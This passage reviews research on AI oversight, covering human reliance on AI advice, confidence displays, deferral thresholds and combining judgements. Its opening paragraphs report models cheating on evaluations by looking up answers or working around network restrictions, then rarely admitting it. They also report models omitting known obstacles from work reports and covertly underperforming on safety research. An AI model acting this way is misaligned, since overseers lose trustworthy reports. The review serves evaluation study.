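OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that showed high test awareness obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models would misbehave. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

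Asking a system about its own conduct is also a weak check. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran five leading models 475 times each. All five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. When asked, they admitted cheating less than half the time. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and admits it in half of those, it has still cheated in about 5% of the runs where it reports no cheating. AISI does not believe the models were trying to deceive anyone, but warns that cheating can mislead users when results are hard to check.

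An agent's reports may also leave out problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles in reports on their work. A supervisor who builds an agent's track record from such reports would count some failures as successes.

Two recent reports suggest that such problems can be hard to detect. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it (described in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

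### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets related requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system instructions covering its accuracy, its limitations and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, guarding against over-reliance, and overriding or stopping it. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and providers must state its accuracy in the instructions.

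None of the three articles requires a system to state its confidence or sets a minimum number of test cases. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties they do impose until 2 December 2027 for systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

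## How people interpret and use the signals

A signal that passes these checks can still lead to bad decisions if supervisors misread or ignore it. Researchers study this by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording when they follow it.

### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is whether a supervisor follows, checks or rejects a system's output. Most experiments leave out checking, so reliance in them is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that they reject.

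On yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right answer. If the system's accuracy is *a*, over-reliance is *o* and under-reliance is *u*, the accuracy of the final decisions is

$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

Very different values of *o* and *u* can give the same accuracy. Suppose a system judges 100 patches as sound or faulty, and 80 of its judgements are right. Three supervisors use it:

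| Supervisor | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs followed | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Ben | 10 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 12.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Carla | 20 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 25% | 0% | 80% |

Ana's review has no effect on the outcome, while Carla catches every error. If following a wrong output costs $10 and rejecting a right one costs $1, Ana's mistakes cost $200, Ben's $110 and Carla's $20. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as a single number equal to decision accuracy, which would be 80% for all three, though it also reports the two kinds of mistake separately.

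Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in people's judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, point out that people who can't tell right advice from wrong will still do better by following more of it, provided the system is better than chance. With the system above, someone who follows a random half of the outputs is right 50% of the time, and someone who follows a random 90% is right 74%. Conversely, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary signs that an added explanation may have made people override fewer wrong recommendations, which average accuracy did not reveal because another effect offset it.

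Studies often measure either over-reliance or under-reliance, but not both. A review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance.

Someone may also agree with a wrong output because they had already made the same mistake. To exclude such cases, many experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) uses two measures of this kind:

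$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{under-reliance}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

Suppose a supervisor ends up agreeing with 12 of 20 wrong outputs, but had given the same wrong answer beforehand in 5 of those 12 cases. Of the other 15 cases, the supervisor switched to the wrong output in 7 and resisted it in 8, so relative self-reliance is 8/15, or 53%.

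All these measures depend on who decides what the right answer was. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images with AI help. Applying an independent radiologist standard later changed the labels of five images. With the same responses, this reclassified 101 from over-reliance to appropriate reliance and 51 from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

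### What readers infer from a fluent answer

Most users of language models never see a confidence figure, so they have to judge answers from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this, using 301 participants and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence computed from the model's token probabilities.

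| AUROC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers' confidence | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because they were used to better answers. Accuracy was only 50% to 63% because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

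In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them identify wrong answers. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and more accurately separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests a model could help readers by matching its wording to its token probabilities, although no participant used a system that did so consistently.

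Two studies also found that people can become more confident in their own decisions for poor reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether it was right, and the type of explanation made no difference. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles became more confident after seeing the AI's answer, whether or not that answer matched the reference label.

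### Explanations and bare probabilities

An explanation might help people find errors or simply persuade them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it supports. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

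They then assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, one of which had no AI help. A similar study gave 80 people in four groups logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both studies, the AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. Error recovery is the share of the AI's wrong answers for which a participant chose the right answer instead. It is a stricter measure than rejection, since someone can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

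| | Puzzles, written explanation | Puzzles, probabilities | LSAT, written explanation | LSAT, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI was right | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Error recovery | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from more than twice as many errors as people who read a language model's explanation. Overall accuracy differed by only 3.5 points because the explanation group agreed with the AI more often when it was right.

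The evidence for this difference is weak. The differences in recovery across the four AI-supported groups were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). The groups also used different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and explanations in one, while a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied the answers and probabilities in the other, so the AI's errors may have been easier to spot in one group. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that the paper's first version called the result a "Persuasion Paradox", a phrase the August 2026 revision dropped.

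On the LSAT questions, written explanations did best on every measure. The paper gives identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a copying error, but the 25-point gap in accuracy is large. SmarterArticles suggests that readers can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text, whereas checking a verbal account of a visual pattern takes much more work. The two studies also used different models, so they can't establish that this explains the difference in results.

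### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A developer can also tell users how often the system has been right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, recruited 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, given facts such as age and occupation. One group worked alone. The other four saw the predictions of an AI that was right 80% of the time, with different additional information:

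- nothing more
- a statement that the AI was 80% accurate
- the AI's confidence in each prediction
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, alongside its overall accuracy

The researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI made mistakes and treated people who fell into the same branch as similar. Each participant made 40 predictions and learned the right answer after each.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The earlier paper, apparently about the same experiment, reports that any information about performance was better than none. It also reports that accuracy on similar cases was only slightly better than confidence at helping people decide when to trust the AI.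 With about 50 people in each group, the result for overall accuracy remains uncertain.

The advantage on confident errors is surprising because the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were both misleadingly high. The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases, and in 4 of these the researchers made sure that both figures were above 80%. Accuracy on similar cases may have misled people less because its values were less extreme, or because people understood a track record better than a probability.

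An overall accuracy figure can help people decide whether to use a system at all. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who knew the AI's accuracy avoided losses by relying on the AI less when its accuracy was poor. But the figure is the same for every case, so supervisors can't use it to decide which outputs to check.

### How access to advice removes "I don't know"

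AI advice can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions each about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the AI in the experiment nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline any question. In the conditions with stakes, they gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

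| Share of questions declined | Participants | No AI | AI available | No AI, with stakes | AI available, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four studies, participants chose whether to ask the AI. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was much the same. Study 2 also measured confidence. When nothing was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

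Stakes made people with access to the AI ask it less often and answer more accurately, but they still answered far too often. In Study 2, participants with access to the AI answered 98% of the questions when stakes applied, but only about 17% of their answers were right, and they needed 50% to break even.

The experiment shows that people may assume an answer is known just because the AI gives one. A supervisor who would have sent a case to a specialist may decide it instead because the screen already shows a verdict. The experiment does not show how often AI advice misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that the AI would get wrong.

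### Speed read as confidence

People also infer confidence from how a system behaves. In a study by Colombatto and Fleming, participants watched a human or an AI make decisions and judged how confident it was. They thought the AI was more confident even when both behaved identically. The difference appeared for visual perception and general knowledge, but was smaller for judgements about emotions. A further experiment traced the illusion of greater AI confidence to prior beliefs about what humans and AI systems could do. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants also judged both humans and AI systems to be more confident when they responded quickly.

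*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged slow predictions to be less accurate when they came from algorithms, but more accurate when they came from humans.

Chatbots may be different. ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* (2026) describes an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov gave 240 people a chatbot that responded after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited longer judged the responses more carefully considered. The results may not conflict, because people don't necessarily think a response is accurate when it seems considered. People may also now expect chatbots to reason before they answer.

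In Tan and Nov's experiment, the delay was artificial and carried no information about the answer. Response time also depends on server load and output length, so supervisors should not use it as a confidence signal unless they have tested it against outcomes.

### Why a calibrated signal may not be enough

Confidence can improve decisions when it separates right advice from wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with scripted advice, half of it wrong. Accuracy rose by 20 points after people saw advice that had high confidence when right or low confidence when wrong, but by only 2 points when the confidence was reversed. The paper calls these conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they differ in something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong. Calibration without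 discrimination, as in System A's ratings, would not have helped.

A signal that is calibrated and discriminates can still mislead a rational supervisor. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* for supervisors who combine the AI's confidence with their own. They call a decision rule monotone if a rise in either confidence never changes an acceptance to a rejection. Monotonicity seems a minimal requirement of rationality, but in infinitely many situations every monotone rule is worse than the best possible rule.

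For example, suppose an AI and a reviewer each assess 400 patches. The AI states a 40% or 70% probability that a patch works, and the reviewer feels either doubtful or confident. Each combination occurs 100 times:

| Patches that work | AI states 40% | AI states 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer doubtful | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Reviewer confident | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patches it rated 40% likely to work do work, as do 140 of the 200 it rated 70%. The reviewer's confidence is also informative, because 60% of the patches the reviewer is confident in work, compared with 50% of the others. But a reviewer who doubts a patch should accept it if the AI rated it 40% and reject it if the AI rated it 70%.

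This could happen if disagreement usually means that the AI or the reviewer has found a real fault, while shared doubt often means only that the code is written in an unfamiliar style. The best rule accepts the patches that both rate highly and those that both doubt (the top left and bottom right of the table), and is right 75% of the time. The best monotone rule accepts only the patches that both rate highly, and is right 70% of the time. A reviewer is unlikely to discover the better rule, because it accepts some patches with lower ratings than the ones it rejects.

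Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human alignment as a remedy. Let *b* be the AI's confidence that the patch works and *h* the reviewer's. The AI's confidence is perfectly aligned if

$$P(\text{works} \mid b', h') \le P(\text{works} \mid b'', h'') \quad \text{whenever } b' \le b'' \text{ and } h' \le h''$$

With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is always optimal. If the inequality can fail by up to α, some monotone rule comes within a fixed multiple of α of the best result. In the example, the largest violation is 0.4, because the success rate is 60% when both are doubtful but only 20% when the reviewer alone is confident.

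One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The AI would then state 60% and 40% for the patches the reviewer doubts, and 20% and 100% for the others. A reviewer who accepted everything above 50% would decide correctly 75% of the time. The system needs the reviewer's confidence before it displays its own, so the displayed number already combines the two judgements.

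*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested the idea on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the first three groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

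That comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment, because the groups also saw different cards. A fourth group provided a cleaner test, because its cards were selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the rate of best guesses rose by about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. Alignment therefore matters in theory, but adjusting the AI's confidence has so far produced only a small practical benefit.

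### Deliberately overconfident advice

If people respond to confidence in predictable but mistaken ways, a developer could adjust the displayed confidence to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks, such as identifying a painting's period or detecting sarcasm. They first recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice that was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated. People changed their answers only about half the time, so they often failed to benefit from advice better than their own judgement.

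The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the confidence display that would lead to the best final answers. With *A* for the log odds of the original advice, the displayed probability was

$$g(A) = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)\bigr)$$

A positive β leaves the recommended answer unchanged but sets a minimum for the confidence displayed with it. With β = 1, for instance, that minimum is 73%.

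The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly assigned each person to see either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the benefit was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the American and British results combined.

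Suppose people are right 65% of the time on their own and follow advice only when its displayed confidence is at least 90%. If advice that is right 80% of the time displays its true confidence, they ignore it and stay at 65%. If it displays 90%, they follow it and reach 80%. Their accuracy rises because they follow more advice, not because they get better at telling right advice from wrong, so over-reliance rises too. If the advice were less accurate than their own judgement, following it would make them less accurate.

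The display also misleads supervisors who take its probabilities at face value. A supervisor who merges patches without checking them when the stated probability of success is at least 90% would expect one failure in ten and get one in five. Supervisors who notice this may start to discount every number, which would remove the display's benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test this, because participants received no feedback on individual questions and the study assumed that their behaviour would not change over time. They acknowledge that the AI can mislead users in their experiments and say that the method is not suitable for practical use.

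### Adjusting the display to the user's trust

A system can also respond to changes in a user's trust while keeping its stated confidence the same. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases. For each case, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

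That rating predicted what they did next. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers used the rating to decide what to show with the next case:

| Trust after the previous case | What the system adds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Reasons why its answer may be right |
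| 5 to 8 | Nothing |
| 9 or 10 | Reasons why its answer may be wrong |

This forms a closed loop, because the display affects the next decision, the outcome affects trust, and trust determines the next display. The system responds to its user's state, whereas the robot in the study by Conlon and colleagues reassesses its own performance.

Showing people reasons to support the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when their trust was low, and showing them reasons to doubt it reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when their trust was high. Decisions became more accurate in both cases. Showing the same explanations in every case was less effective and sometimes harmful. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. The message was also false, because the system did no additional reasoning.

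The thresholds do not depend on how reliable the system is. The simulated AIs were right 71% or 64% of the time, so trust of 9 or 10 was probably too high. For a system right 99% of the time, the same rating would be reasonable, and reasons for doubt would mostly push users away from correct answers. A developer would therefore need to set the thresholds using the system's measured success rate.

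The system also needed users to report their trust after every case, which few supervisors would do in daily work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone, using simple rules and trained models, but none could reliably identify when trust was too low or too high.

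## Deciding whose judgement prevails

Because people often misjudge when to follow an AI system, an organisation may want to settle in advance who decides which cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the example of a chest X-ray that either a classifier or a radiologist can read for pneumonia. A hospital could arrange this in three ways:

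- The classifier decides some X-rays and passes the rest to the radiologist.
- The radiologist reads every X-ray but adopts the classifier's verdict when the two differ.
- The hospital combines the two judgements, for example by averaging their probabilities.

Deference means letting another party's judgement decide a case when one's own judgement differs. A radiologist, for example, defers only when giving up their own verdict. In research on "learning to defer", however, a machine defers whenever it passes a case to a person, even if the two would have agreed.

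### The review threshold

Suppose a machine's answer has probability *p* of being right, a wrong answer costs *L*, a review costs *c*, and the reviewer, whose answer replaces the machine's, is right with probability *h*. Letting the machine act alone costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, while a review costs *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*. The machine should therefore act alone when

$$(1-p)L < c + (1-h)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > h - \frac{c}{L}$$

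If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the machine should act alone when its chance of being right is above 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. Sending an answer to review costs $70 on average, the $20 fee plus $50 for the reviewer's errors. Acting alone on an answer with a 97% chance of being right costs $30 on average, so that answer should not be reviewed.

Now suppose the machine reports 95% confidence in a group of answers, but only 80% of them are right. The organisation lets them through without review, expecting errors to cost $50 per case, less than the $70 for a review. The real cost averages $200 per case, which is $130 more than a review. Underconfidence is less expensive here, because an unnecessary review wastes at most $70.

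The threshold depends on the reviewer as much as on the machine. If the reviewer were right only 80% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.78, and the organisation would be right to let the same answers through. The relevant accuracy is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that reach review, a figure the READY study assumed.

For a reviewer who is always right, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. The 75% threshold for merging patches is an example, where *c* is one hour for a check and *L* is four hours for a repair. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this formula gives the only threshold that minimises expected cost when the machine's estimates are calibrated, and that a larger constant bias in the estimates leads to a higher expected cost.

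Researchers tested when language models choose to escalate, or hand a decision to a person. Eight models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, in four main domains. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on similar cases. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated. From these choices, the researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was very high.

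None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the prompt had not mentioned any costs. But an organisation that replaces one model with another could greatly change how many cases reach its reviewers without changing any instructions. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

If a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, a model should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 75%. Stating these costs in the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs had little effect without reasoning (62% to 64%), but the two together raised the share to 79%. Training Qwen on worked cost calculations brought its share close to 100%, even in a domain left out of the training. But the prompt supplied the model's accuracy, so the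 model only had to do the arithmetic. Without that figure, the trained model made up accuracy estimates, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%.

Even a correct threshold doesn't help if confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. In a small test of 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash across four benchmarks, low confidence helped identify which answers needed review in structured question answering but was of little use in software engineering. This fits the near-chance AUROCs that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents. If an agent's patches work 35% of the time whatever confidence it states, every patch falls below the 0.93 threshold and goes to review.

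### Learning when to hand over a case

The review rule is a version of the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed long before language models. A machine with a reject option can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and should do so when its expected cost of error exceeds that penalty. In the example above, the penalty is the $70 cost of a review. A fixed penalty makes sense only if the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case.

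Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption. For case *i*, let *yᵢ* be the right answer, *mᵢ* the machine's answer and *dᵢ* the person's. Let *sᵢ* be 1 if the machine hands over the case and 0 if it answers, and let ℓ be the cost of an answer. Training with a reject option minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\gamma\bigr]$$

where γ is the fixed penalty. Learning to defer replaces the penalty with the cost of the person's own answer:

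$$\sum_i \bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, d_i)\bigr]$$

Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent, for a suitable penalty, if the person's answers incur the same loss in every case. If the loss varies, the machine may need to keep cases it is bad at because the person is even worse at them. Their example is a machine that often misses non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer without the usual dark colour, and a doctor who misses it even more often.

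To see what this can cost, suppose that 90% of cases are pigmented. The machine is right on 94% of these and 70% of the others, and its stated confidence matches those rates. The doctor is right on 97% and 60%, or 93.3% overall. With the same costs as before, a single threshold based on the doctor's overall accuracy is 0.933 − 0.02 = 0.913. The machine would therefore keep the pigmented cases and hand over the non-pigmented ones, which is the wrong way round:

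| Policy | Cost, pigmented | Cost, non-pigmented | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | $60 (machine) | $420 (doctor) | $96 |
| Machine decides everything | $60 | $300 | $84 |
| Doctor decides everything | $50 | $420 | $87 |
| Separate threshold for each kind | $50 (doctor) | $300 (machine) | $75 |

The single threshold does worse than either party deciding alone, even though the machine is perfectly calibrated. With separate thresholds of 0.95 and 0.58, each party decides the cases it can handle at lower cost than the other.

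Madras and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased machine should hand the doctor fewer of that group's cases. Their experiments supported the method but used simulated decision-makers.

Mozannar and Sontag train a model to answer and to decide when to hand over to an expert, learning both together from samples of the expert's decisions. The number of errors the model and expert make as a team is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves it the same. They minimise a smooth score instead. The score is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also minimises the team's errors.

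Both methods require knowing how the person would have decided cases that the machine now decides. To avoid the selective labels problem, the organisation can send a random sample of those cases to reviewers who haven't seen the machine's answers.

### Why calibrated judgements can combine badly

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show that when both parties judge every case, calibration alone can't guarantee that combining their probabilities will be more accurate than relying on either party alone. They consider fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, and call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party in any possible situation. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

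A small example shows what can go wrong. An AI and a reviewer each rate 100 patches as either 80% or 40% likely to work:

| AI's rating | Reviewer's rating | Patches | Patches that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose an AI system and its human supervisor each rate the same 100 patches, giving 50 an 80% chance of working and the other 50 a 40% chance. Both are calibrated, since 40 of the patches that each rates at 80% work, as do 20 of those that each rates at 40%. Each is right 70% of the time when judging alone. They disagree on 20 patches, all of which fail. If the organisation follows whichever party is more confident, it accepts all 20, because an 80% rating is further from 50% than a 40% rating. The combined decisions are then right only 60% of the time. Averaging the two probabilities gives the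 same result, because the average for a disputed patch is 60%.

An organisation with a record of both parties' ratings and the outcomes would see that disputed patches fail. It could accept a patch only if both parties favour it, and be right 80% of the time. But this rule isn't safe in general. If we swap successes and failures in the example, so that the ratings become 20% and 60% and every disputed patch works, the rule is right only 60% of the time, while each party alone is still right 70% of the time.

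Even a calibrated 95% rating can be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees. A calibrated rating of 100% is the exception, because every case that receives it is a success, even when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe arrangement, in which one party has the main authority and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A supervisor's feeling of certainty isn't enough for this, because the supervisor must be right every time they are certain.

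The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails. It also doesn't apply when there is more information about how the judgements relate. For example, if three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. But a person and an AI may have learned from the same sources, so their errors may not be independent. Instead of assuming independence, a system can learn how their judgements relate from joint records, as in learning to defer.

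*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses records of people's past errors to select experts for each image, based on which labels they tend to confuse. A machine uses conformal prediction to produce a short list of possible labels, and the experts must choose from that list. In simulations with real human labels, this method worked better than choosing experts at random.

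### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when an AI adds useful information, people may combine it badly with what they already know. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a blood test then quadruples the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI that has seen only the same blood test also reports 80%. If the doctor treats this as a second, independent finding, they will quadruple the odds again to 16 to 1, or 94%. If treatment is justified only above 90%, counting the test twice will lead the doctor to treat the patient when the evidence doesn't justify it.

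Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who make this mistake, known as correlation neglect. They define the value of a signal as the reduction in expected loss from using it as well as possible. With *H* for the person's information and *A* for the AI's output, the AI's marginal value is

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H)$$

The benefit of AI assistance is this marginal value minus the loss from using the AI's output badly. In the blood-test example, the marginal value is zero, so only the loss remains.

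An AI's findings can also be more useful when combined with a person's than they would be alone. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and treatment is justified when the probability of disease is above 50%. The doctor and the AI have independent findings, each of which multiplies the odds by 20. Either finding alone raises the probability to 17%, which is too low to change the decision. Together they raise it to 80%, which justifies treatment.

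According to the model, the best arrangement depends on overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm because it adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. The AI alone eventually does best in every row, but only because people in the model never get better at using it. An organisation could help reviewers improve by showing them which evidence the AI used, so that they can discount what they already know.

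### Conditions for beating both parties

Some teams of a person and an AI system outperform either one working alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call this synergy and derive conditions for it from who is right in each case. The rules in the no-free-lunch theorem use only the two judgements, whereas the final decision in their framework can also depend on details of the case.

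If the final decision always matches the parties when they agree, only disagreements matter. The team then beats the AI exactly when the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overriding it:

$$P(\text{AI wrong, person right, final right}) > P(\text{AI right, person wrong, final wrong})$$

The team beats the person under the same condition, with the roles reversed. Suppose that, out of 100 patches, the AI and the reviewer both judge 65 correctly, only the AI is right on 15, only the reviewer is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the AI is right on 80 and the reviewer on 75. If the final decision follows the AI on 12 of its 15 and the reviewer on 7 of their 10, the team is right on 84. Compared with the AI alone, the team corrects seven errors and adds three.

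A team that follows this pattern could be right on at most 90 of the patches, because neither party catches the errors they both make. If the reviewer were right only on patches that the AI also judged correctly, the team could not beat the AI. Two moderately accurate parties with different weaknesses can therefore have more to gain from working together than two excellent ones with the same weaknesses.

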